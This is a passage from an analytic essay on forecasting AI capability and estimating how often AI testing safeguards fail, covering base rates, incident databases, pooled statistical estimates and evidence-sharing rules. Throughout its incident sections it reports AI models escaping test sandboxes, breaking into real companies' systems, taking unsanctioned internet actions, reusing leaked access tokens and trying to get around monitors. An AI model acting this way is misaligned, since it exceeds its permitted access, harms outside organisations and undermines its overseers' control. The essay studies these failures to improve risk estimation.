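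The specialists' advantage didn't extend to the whole tournament, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Participants' accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-term risks, so we can't use the AI results to judge whether 2 percent or 12 percent is closer to the truth.

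The scores alone also don't explain why the superforecasters expected so little of AI. They may have relied on past rates, distrusted excitement about a new technology, or known less about it. The causes are easier to see in a later set of forecasts, because the institute published an analysis of people's reasons.

### One solution in 25 years

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That August and September, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the experts' median forecasts: a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040.

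Many panelists who gave low probabilities cited the record of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by the end of 2030 and 46 percent by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost match the experts' medians. The match may be a coincidence, since panelists who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the record or argued that AI had made it irrelevant.

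AI solved two of the problems within 15 months. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an internal system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. In November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. At one solution per 25 years, the chance of two within 15 months was about 0.1 percent.

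The panel's forecasts may still score well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. The earliest possible date for the fluid problem is therefore September 2028. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed this rule and gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, which will almost certainly prove a good forecast. But a developer planning its protections needs to know when a model gains an ability, which can be years before a committee recognises it.

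Forecasters had a good reason to move away from the historical rate. It came from years in which people worked on these problems without capable AI, and who does the work directly affects how quickly problems are solved. Forecasters also had measurements of AI's ability, which had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad a month before the survey. This makes AI's progress something like a "broken leg", a specific fact that overrides a base rate. It was much less clear how far forecasters should move. One mathematician on the panel objected that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems can take a whole career. Models were also solving fewer than a tenth of the hardest questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

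The people building AI did not clearly forecast better. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Many panelists with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts tended to ignore it or dismiss it as corporate talk. Hassabis was about right on the timing, although OpenAI announced the solution. OpenAI's own staff were too pessimistic about the six open problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, of the company's system. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set the system to work on all six on 1 September, a week before it announced the proof.

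OpenAI started this attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had resolved two of the problems. It therefore revised its plans in response to a reported success elsewhere before it could examine the evidence. Developers seldom responded so readily to failures elsewhere before July 2026, but a rumoured success is also easier to act on, because it gives developers an idea of what to try and reason to think it could work.

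### Averages and trends

An average of past years is a poor forecast of anything that grows quickly. Suppose a measure of AI ability is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years. Three forecasters use these figures to predict the next three years.

| Method | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Latest value plus the average yearly increase | 19.75 | 23.5 | 27.25 |
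| Continued doubling | 32 | 64 | 128 |

If the doubling continues, the average is about five times too low in year 6 and twenty times too low in year 8. The second forecaster assumes that the value grows by the same amount every year, and is also nearly five times too low by year 8. The third forecaster notices that each value is twice the one before and gets all three years right.

A base rate can do even worse than an average if it counts only whether something has happened. Suppose a gold medal requires a value of 30, and the measure stays below 30 for five years and passes it in the sixth. After five years the base rate is zero, however close the measure came. For the same reason, a model's failure at a task is soon out of date when its abilities are growing fast. On 12 August 2026, Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, reported that Claude had made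 significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but could not prove the hypothesis itself, which was proved 14 weeks later.

Trends are harder to find for rare events. Only one of the seven Millennium problems has been solved, so a forecaster has nothing to fit a curve to. Curves exist for other measures, such as test scores, but even when scores are rising steeply, a forecaster may not know what score corresponds to solving a Millennium problem.

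Forecasters did better when they had a trend to work with. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, they forecast 88 percent and the result was about 81 percent. Their largest error on a test was for Cybench, which measures hacking skill. They forecast 62 percent, and models reached 82 percent. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and partly because they expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on such a test.

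Trends can also mislead. Many of the same forecasters assumed that the revenue of leading AI companies would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. If growth in the example above stopped after year 5, the third forecaster's estimate for year 8 would be eight times too high. Test scores can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed 100 percent.

The institute's panel has since raised its expectations, though perhaps not by enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's *time horizon*, the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At a success rate of 80 percent, the time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4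 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the time horizon had risen by more than four fifths of what the median expert expected over eight months.

The superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts on this question. Their median date for AI reaching eight-hour tasks was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. The comparison with 2022 is loose because the panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, but the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society over the previous nine months by more than the experts had.

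### What training in comparison classes achieved

The best experimental evidence that outside views help comes from four forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none. The training took no more than an hour and taught people to look for a class of comparable cases and its base rate, average several estimates and watch for common biases, among other habits. Each year the volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

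The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gives and what happens, so lower scores are better. Training improved scores by 10 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 6 percent in the third and 7 percent in the fourth. The effect was consistent but small. A forecaster who always gave 70 percent to the outcome that occurred would improve their score by 10 percent if they gave it 71.5 percent instead.

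It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from comparison classes. In the first year, the project trained another group to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions, and that group's scores improved by 11 percent. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which of ten principles they had used. When the researchers analyzed all ten together, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better scores. But the forecasters chose when to use comparison classes, and those who often used them may have been better forecasters anyway.

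Base rates also work better for world affairs than for AI. In most months countries don't test missiles or leave currency unions, and the past frequency of these events is a reasonable guide to the coming year. The experiment therefore supports starting from a comparison class when the causes are fairly stable, but it provides little evidence about AI, where the main cause, the ability of the models, changes every few months.

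The 2022 tournament doesn't support replacing past data with expert judgment, though. On the resolved questions, neither individual superforecasters nor individual specialists beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Combining everybody's forecasts helped considerably but still did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all the subjects in the tournament, and questions about slow changes and rare events favoured the rules. They still suggest that a forecaster who rejects a past average should try a trend before relying on a detailed story.

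### Who chooses the class

Whether a trend counts as an outside view depends on how the term is defined, which is one of Kokotajlo's objections to it in *Taboo “Outside View”*. Somebody had told him that forecasts of AI rising rapidly past human ability have to use the outside view because nobody has seen such a rise. He thought this was backwards, because reference classes work well when there are many past cases, so a lack of experience is a reason to trust them less.

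Kokotajlo also criticised the common habit of averaging an estimate from outside methods with one from inside methods, using weights chosen by intuition. He argued that the research on forecasting tournaments doesn't recommend this, nor does it recommend adding time to an estimate because projects usually run late, unless the forecaster has data on how late they run. He proposed that people stop using the term "outside view" and name the method instead. A reviewer who found the distinction valuable preferred a milder rule, that people should pause and consider saying which method they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his stronger version. Either rule would help readers see whether a forecast is based on counted cases or on the forecaster's sense of what is normal.

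A forecaster who names the method must still choose which cases to count. Mayland rejected the rate of one solution in 25 years because the Millennium problems are much older than the prize. He estimated their average age at about 100 years. One solution per century implies about a 5 percent chance of another by 2030, compared with 19 percent for one in 25 years. He was unsure whether progress on mathematical tests was a relevant reference class at all. He finally gave 40 percent for 2030 and said that Hassabis's statement had influenced him most.

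A forecaster who wanted a low number could have used only the century's rate and defended the choice reasonably. Similarly, the Swiss waste forecast would have needed no uplift at the median if deep mines had been the reference class. Forecasters can limit this kind of selection by choosing the class before they calculate the answer, or by publishing the results for every class they considered. But using several classes doesn't help if they share a fault. Both of Mayland's rates came from years before AI could do advanced mathematics, so any average of the two would also have been too low.

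### When "AI is different" can't lose

Anyone who says that AI is different in kind from everything before it can reject every unwelcome comparison. A critic argued in 2026 that evidence can no longer count against this reasoning, at least when it is used to argue that AI threatens humanity. If people cite earlier technologies that caused less harm than feared, a believer can reply that a superintelligent system doesn't belong in any such sample. If they point to practical obstacles, the believer can reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round them. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, the believer can always assume it has whatever property makes the next comparison fail. Today's models can't be used as evidence against the claim either, since it concerns later ones.

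A reader replied that history is a good guide to only some questions about AI. Past technologies may help predict how quickly businesses adopt AI. Electricity and television didn't automate all intellectual work, but that is weak evidence that AI won't, because it is much clearer how AI could. On this view, reasoning from concepts has serious faults, but forecasters have nothing better for some questions.

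The mathematics of 2026 shows that the claim "AI is different" can be tested, though the critic is right about claims that exclude every possible test. Panelists who said that AI would exceed the past rate of one solution in 25 years would have been wrong if no solution had appeared by 2040. The claim is useful when forecasters specify which past rate will stop holding, in which direction and by when. Sceptics can also avoid evidence, if they respond to each success by saying that the task never required real intelligence.

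People who worry about AI use the claim to set aside reassuring records, such as the many past technologies that humanity survived, but a developer could also use it to set aside alarming ones, such as escapes from other companies' tests. Either is being inconsistent if they reject only the records that count against their own view.

### Faster progress is not fewer failures

The errors in these forecasts were mostly about what AI can do. A safety forecast also has to estimate how often protections fail, and a proof about fluids is no evidence of whether engineers leave network connections open. If anything, rapid progress is a reason to expect the same failures to do more harm.

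Suppose engineers mistakenly leave a connection open in one test run in 1,000. An older model finds and misuses it in 5 percent of those runs, or one break-in per 20,000 runs. A more capable model does so in 50 percent of them, or one per 2,000 runs. The engineers make mistakes as often as before, but the older model's record understates the new risk tenfold. A developer could correctly say that this record no longer applies, but that shouldn't reassure them.

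Forecasters underestimated some dangerous abilities, including the skill that Cybench measures, which models used in the break-ins of 2026. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI thinks they erred mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. A company that scheduled its protections by their median forecasts would have had them ready too late.

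More capable models may also improve protections. Anthropic's automated attacks, for example, found more weaknesses in its filters than outside testers did. A developer could fairly forecast fewer failures, but only if measurements of the protections themselves supported it. Without such measurements, it is sensible to expect models' abilities to follow their recent steep trend and protections to fail at least as often as before.

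## What AI incident records can say about one developer's risk

To measure how often protections fail, a forecaster needs both the number of failures and the exposure, such as the number of test runs. Several organisations publish lists of AI incidents, but these lists contain only some of the failures and hardly any information about exposure, so they cannot serve as a reference class on their own.

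### How incidents enter the public records

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds incidents in news coverage. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents by cause and type of risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions behind such records and finds that they differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm or near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

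These records depend heavily on publicity. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September. Anyone who compared developers' public records that summer would have found Google's clean.

A typical entry is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, about the British test in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. It combines four reports, one from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and three from news outlets. It names both Anthropic and OpenAI as developers, so a count of incidents per developer would give each company one, although Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 actions. The description omits the number of test runs, which is in AISI's report. The entry's only statistic is its number of reports, which measures publicity. An entry about defamatory autocomplete suggestions in 2011 has 27 reports, as many as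 one about a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant.

The OECD's monitor has two entries for the single break-in that Meta confirmed in August 2026, both with descriptions labelled as AI-generated. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* describes changes to another company's systems and lists the harm as economic. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* reports no damage and lists the harm as reputational. It also calls the model "misconfigured", though the mistake was in the test's set-up.

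A forecaster who counted entries would therefore attribute two incidents to Meta. Deleting one entry would correct the total, but the forecaster would still have to decide which description to believe. The second entry also shows that the monitor can apply its own definition loosely, since it counts the attack itself as actual harm while reporting that no damage occurred.

Dates are unreliable too. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic disclosed the incidents and more than four months after the first of them. A forecaster who sorts such entries by year will put some in the year of the news coverage instead of the year of the incident.

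### What the yearly totals leave out

In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55 percent each year. They argue that the rise signals a widening gap between how fast companies release AI and how well they can assure its safety. They also consider the totals severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only serious ones.

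Both claims may be true, but the totals alone can't establish the first. Recorded incidents rose by a factor of 2.4 between 2023 and 2025. If AI use tripled over that period, incidents per use fell by about a fifth. If it grew by only half, incidents per use rose by about 60 percent. The total would also rise if journalists paid more attention to AI.

Even a complete count of incidents would be a poor reference class for most forecasts developers make. The harms Williams and Scurrell review include a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and a $25 million fraud that used a fake video conference. None of these helps an engineer estimate the chance that a hacking test will reach a real company.

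An engineer could pick out the relevant entries in AI incident databases, but would often find too little information in them to establish a cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that reporting to these databases is voluntary, so the entries usually lack sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. Without knowing the cause, neither a developer nor its critics can show whether its system differs in a way that matters from the one in the incident.

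### What developers can see for themselves

Developers have much fuller records. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. In some, models escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites or tried to get around monitors. Mills relies on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

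This figure is not comparable with the 362 public incidents of 2025 because it includes failed attempts and some events from tests where staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the events are not known to have harmed anyone. Companies that run hundreds of thousands of tests should also expect a large total. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs on tasks it couldn't solve without escaping. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, though ordinary tests should produce fewer.

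The failed escapes could still be valuable to a forecaster. In the dispute over flu research, infections among laboratory workers would have been more informative than the absence of a pandemic, because they should happen more often. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Developers' own records also have gaps. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors caught only 62 percent of the incidents in generative AI cloud services, and people reported the other 38 percent.

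According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the attack on Hugging Face as a one-off and expect later disclosures to be less severe. They reason that OpenAI has since improved its controls, and that the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model. Better controls are a relevant difference if OpenAI has measured their effect. The unreleased model is a weaker reason, because developers run many of these tests to examine models before release.

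### What a clean record is worth

Anthropic's first search is unusual because the company published the number of incidents and the number of runs it checked. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. OpenAI did not give the number of runs when it described its own case in tests by the contractor Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) doesn't give one for Google's three incidents either.

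Suppose another developer has completed 20,000 similar runs without an incident and concludes that its tests are safer than Anthropic's. At Anthropic's rate, it should expect 0.43 incidents in that many runs. If incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^−0.43, or about 65 percent. Even if its true rate were twice Anthropic's, it would have a 43 percent chance of seeing none.

The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the developer's true rate. After 20,000 clean runs, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 20,000, or 15 per 100,000, which is seven times Anthropic's. The developer would need about 141,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit below Anthropic's rate.

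Runs also differ in how much opportunity they give a model to cause an incident. Irregular found that incidents usually happened late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems lasted 10 to 34 hours. If most of the other developer's 20,000 runs were short exercises, they gave its models less opportunity to cause an incident than the same number of long runs would have.

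A developer may also have a clean record only because nobody has looked for incidents. On 20 July 2026, Anthropic knew of no such incidents in its own tests, but it only began searching for them three days later.

### Combining two records

The developer should take its 20,000 clean runs into account without estimating its risk as zero. *Pooling* estimates one organisation's risk by combining its record with those of others. The usual method starts with a *prior*, which is what a forecaster would believe about the rate before seeing the developer's own record.

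For counts of rare events, statisticians often use a *gamma distribution* as the prior. Two numbers define it, a shape *a* and an exposure *b*. They work like an imaginary earlier record of *a* incidents in *b* runs, much as the rule of succession uses imaginary past cases. The average rate under this prior is *a*/*b*. If the developer then has *k* incidents in *E* runs, the forecaster adds the real record to the imaginary one:

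estimated rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *E*)

This is a weighted average of the developer's own rate, *k*/*E*, and the prior rate, *a*/*b*. The weight on the developer's own rate is *E*/(*b* + *E*), so it grows as the developer completes more runs.

A forecaster could use Anthropic's rate of one incident per 47,000 runs as the prior by setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 47,000. For the developer with no incidents in 20,000 runs, the estimate is then 1 in 67,000, or about 1.5 per 100,000. The developer's own record has a weight of 20,000/67,000, or 0.30, so having no incidents lowers the estimate by about 30%.

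Using 1 in 47,000 instead of the full 3 in 141,006 keeps the rate but gives Anthropic's record only a third of the influence. The more developers' true rates vary, the less reliable one company's record is as a guide to another's, and the more the developer's own record should count. The table shows how this variation affects the clean developer's estimate. The first column measures the variation as the standard deviation of developers' true rates divided by the average rate.

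| Variation between developers | *a* | *b* | Weight on own record | Estimate per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 4 | 188,000 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Equal to the average | 1 | 47,000 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Twice the average | 0.25 | 11,750 | 0.63 | 0.8 |

Nobody can measure this variation from one company's figures, so choosing a row takes judgment. A developer that believes it is very different from Anthropic would choose the last row and could defend an estimate well below half of Anthropic's rate. Someone who thinks developers are much alike would stay close to 2.1. The formula shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of row.

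### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic found its fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had overlooked. If the overlooked set was very small, the rate becomes 4 in about 141,000, or 2.8 per 100,000. The developer with 20,000 runs would then have a 57 percent chance of recording no incidents, instead of 65 percent. With *a* still at 1, *b* falls to about 35,000 and the pooled estimate rises from 1.5 to 1.8 per 100,000.

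But the overlooked runs also add to the exposure. If there were about 47,000 of them, the extra incident would leave the rate unchanged at 2.1. Fewer runs would raise the rate, and more would lower it. A newly discovered incident therefore doesn't always mean the risk is higher than people thought.

Dividing the four incidents by the roughly 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search gives a rate of less than one incident per 100 million, over 3,000 times lower than the rate from the hacking tests. But that search included training, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents, where a model would rarely have had a reason to attack a company. A developer that wanted a reassuring figure could choose this denominator, though Anthropic didn't.

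The other developer's search could be incomplete too. If that developer had examined only half of its 20,000 runs, the forecaster should enter 10,000 for *E*. With the original prior, the estimate would then be about 1.8 per 100,000, and the developer's own record would have a weight of only 0.18.

### Several incidents, one fault

All these calculations assume that incidents happen independently, but Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests from one contractor that had left an internet connection open. In *Deviant Machines*, a study of the 2026 cases, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) of Georgetown University distinguish an incident from a run of a test, a single action, and a *complex*, which is a group of incidents with the same organisation, environment and chronology. Anthropic's cases form one complex with four incidents and seven runs. AISI's test is one complex with ten runs and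 19 actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid don't estimate how often such behaviour occurs, because the cases became known through selective disclosure.

In August, a public dispute began over what counts as one incident. Irregular wrote that the later disclosures by its customers concerned the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular had not published a total.

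Woodward is right about harm, since each organisation that a model broke into was a separate victim. But Irregular has a point when it comes to forecasting how often contractors leave connections open, because the cases may all come from one mistake. Counting them as several independent failures would make such mistakes look more common than the evidence shows.

There may have been more than one mistake, though. Irregular traced the shared issue to a single scenario, in which a fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic reported that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the clash of names explains only one of those incidents. All three involved the open connection.

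Which developers should worry depends on why the connection was open. If someone at Irregular chose a wrong setting, the case is most relevant to Irregular's other customers. But Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, and a source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, the reference class is much wider, because any developer that hires an outside firm could have such a misunderstanding.

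A shared fault also means that exposure should be counted in test set-ups rather than runs. Suppose the clean developer's 20,000 runs came from 20 set-ups, with 1,000 runs of each. Engineers configured a connection only 20 times, so the developer has 20 chances to learn how often they get it wrong. Even if it knew that all 20 were sealed, the share of set-ups with a fault could still be as high as 15 percent under the rule of three.

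The clean runs don't show that the set-ups were sealed, either. Irregular found that the vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation even though the connection was open, and that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a set-up with an open connection would have a 90 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without an incident. Trying to reach the internet from inside the test machine would be far more informative than those 1,000 runs.

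### The test set-up and the developer's name

In AISI's test, agents with internet access switched on took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 percent. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or 0.004 percent. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, partly because AISI also counted milder actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. But even if only one in ten of its cases had met Anthropic's standard, AISI's rate would still be nearly 200 times higher.

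The test conditions are a better explanation for that gap than differences between developers, which can't explain most of it because Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in both sets of tests. In Irregular's tests, Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they had no internet access, while AISI didn't explain in its prompt how its agents could use theirs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve without going outside the test. AISI doubts that this is the whole explanation, because some agents went outside even when they had the instructions they needed.

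The 122 runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. A repeat of the test with the same settings might therefore produce a figure very different from 8.2 percent.

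The choice of model still mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Mythos 5's rate was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that difference is small compared with the difference between the two kinds of test.

A developer's name is also a poor guide to how its models will behave. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 break-in with eight of its models, the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. In another simulation, which tested whether models would try to leave their sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried most often, in 70 percent of runs. Mythos 5.1 never tried, although it took severely harmful actions in 33 percent of runs in the first simulation. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact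 order, because the results depend on details of the automated system that ran the simulations, but the results still make it hard to defend a single rate for "Anthropic's models".

A forecaster would therefore do better to group tests first by their conditions and then by model. These conditions include whether the model has internet access, what the instructions allow and whether the model can solve the task within the rules. The company still matters because it decides how carefully staff check a test beforehand and how soon they read the logs, but a forecaster can compare those practices directly.

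Narrower classes contain fewer cases. Only 43 runs used Mythos 5 under AISI's conditions, and those runs influenced one another. Narrow classes also become outdated quickly. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and later wrote that it hadn't revisited this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

### How nuclear plants use one another's failures

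Nuclear engineers also have few failures to learn from. A plant may run for years without a particular kind of pump failing, but that doesn't mean the pump can't fail. Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003) explain the standard solution in the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published as NUREG/CR-6823. Analysts use data from the whole industry to form a prior for a single plant, then update it with the plant's own record. They can use the gamma formula above for events that occur over time, and a similar one for equipment that either works or fails when needed.

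For example, suppose plants across an industry have a certain fault once every 30 years on average, and one plant has run for ten years without it. With *a* set to 1 and *b* to 30 years, the estimate for that plant is one fault in 40 years. Its clean record lowers the estimated fault rate, but by far less than its managers might claim from that record alone.

Nuclear analysts have records of failures and operating hours for each of many plants, so they can estimate how much plants differ and set *a* and *b* from data instead of judgment. A forecaster with figures from only one AI developer has to guess which row of the earlier table applies.

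Analysts also choose their classes by equipment and type of failure more than by owner. A pump that stands idle until an emergency belongs in a different class from one that runs all day, even at the same plant. This is much like grouping AI tests by their conditions. Analysts treat failures with a common cause separately, as when one bad batch of fuel stops two backup generators.

The method also requires checking that the plant belongs with the others, and the same check would work for AI. Suppose a developer had five incidents in 20,000 runs, a rate of 25 per 100,000. Pooling with the original prior would reduce its estimate to 9 per 100,000. But if that prior were right, a developer would have only about a 0.2 percent chance of five or more incidents in so few runs. It would be sensible to conclude that something is wrong with its tests. Averaging its record with Anthropic's would hide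 the problem by making the developer look safer.

Industry-wide data work best for equipment that changes slowly. A pump design may stay in service for decades, while developers replace their models every few months. The rate at which people misconfigure tests may therefore be the part of an AI record that stays useful longest, because the same kinds of engineers keep doing that work. To estimate that rate, each developer would need to count its test set-ups, how many had an unintended connection, and how often a model used one. Anthropic published its runs and incidents, but estimating how often engineers leave a connection open requires the number of set-ups.

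## Rules and agreements that make developers use each other's evidence

Nuclear analysts can estimate a fault rate for one plant because other plants have reported theirs. Rules about sharing evidence can require an organisation to report its own incidents, to receive other organisations' reports, and to use those reports when estimating its own risk. An air accident shows why reporting alone isn't enough.

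In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a hill. The crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the hill, killing all 92 people aboard.

Two sets of public rules now cover frontier AI developers: the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Developers have also made private arrangements. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have an agreement with each other, and Anthropic requires certain practices of outside testers.

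| Arrangement | Report own incidents | Receive others' reports | Use them in a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, to a regulator | Only what the regulator passes on | Yes, for similar models |
| SB 53 | Yes, above a high threshold | No, apart from a yearly anonymised summary | No |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Yes, on agreed subjects | Yes, among members | No known duty |
| Anthropic's practices for testers | Not among the published practices | No | Testers must take set precautions |

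### Learning from other organisations' failures

Studies of older industries suggest that organisations learn from failures, including each other's, though not always when they most need to. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and retained what they learned from failures for longer. If AI developers are similar, an account of one escaped test should teach them more than several announcements that nothing went wrong.

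Baum and Dahlin (2007) examined American freight railways from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. A railway learned mainly from its own experience when its accident rate was close to the level it aimed for. When the rate moved away from that level, the railway learned less from its own experience and more from other railways'. American railways had to report serious accidents to a federal regulator throughout this period, so evidence from other railways existed even when a railway learned little from it. An AI developer that is satisfied with its own record may likewise neglect its rivals' reports, even if a rule requires rivals to share them.

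In both studies, the researchers inferred learning from later results without observing anyone read a report. Rockets and trains also change more slowly than AI models, so an old failure stays relevant for longer. The studies are evidence that organisations can learn from failures, but weaker evidence of how much AI developers would learn.

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also set up a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports and alerts the FAA and airlines to hazards. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

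NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives airlines access to reports of one another's near misses, which are much more common than crashes. But because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. A similar system for AI could reveal new kinds of failure, but not how common they are.

### What the European code requires

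The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Companies can show compliance by signing and following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance by other means. The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), 12 days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face.

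The code requires signatories to use other developers' evidence. When they identify a model's risks, they must take into account relevant information about "similar models", including serious incidents and near misses. They must also gather information that isn't tied to any one model. The code's suggested methods include "reviewing and analysing historical incident data and incident databases". Signatories must then use this information to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

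After release, a developer still has to update its report to the regulator if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model undermines the developer's reasons for considering its own model safe enough.

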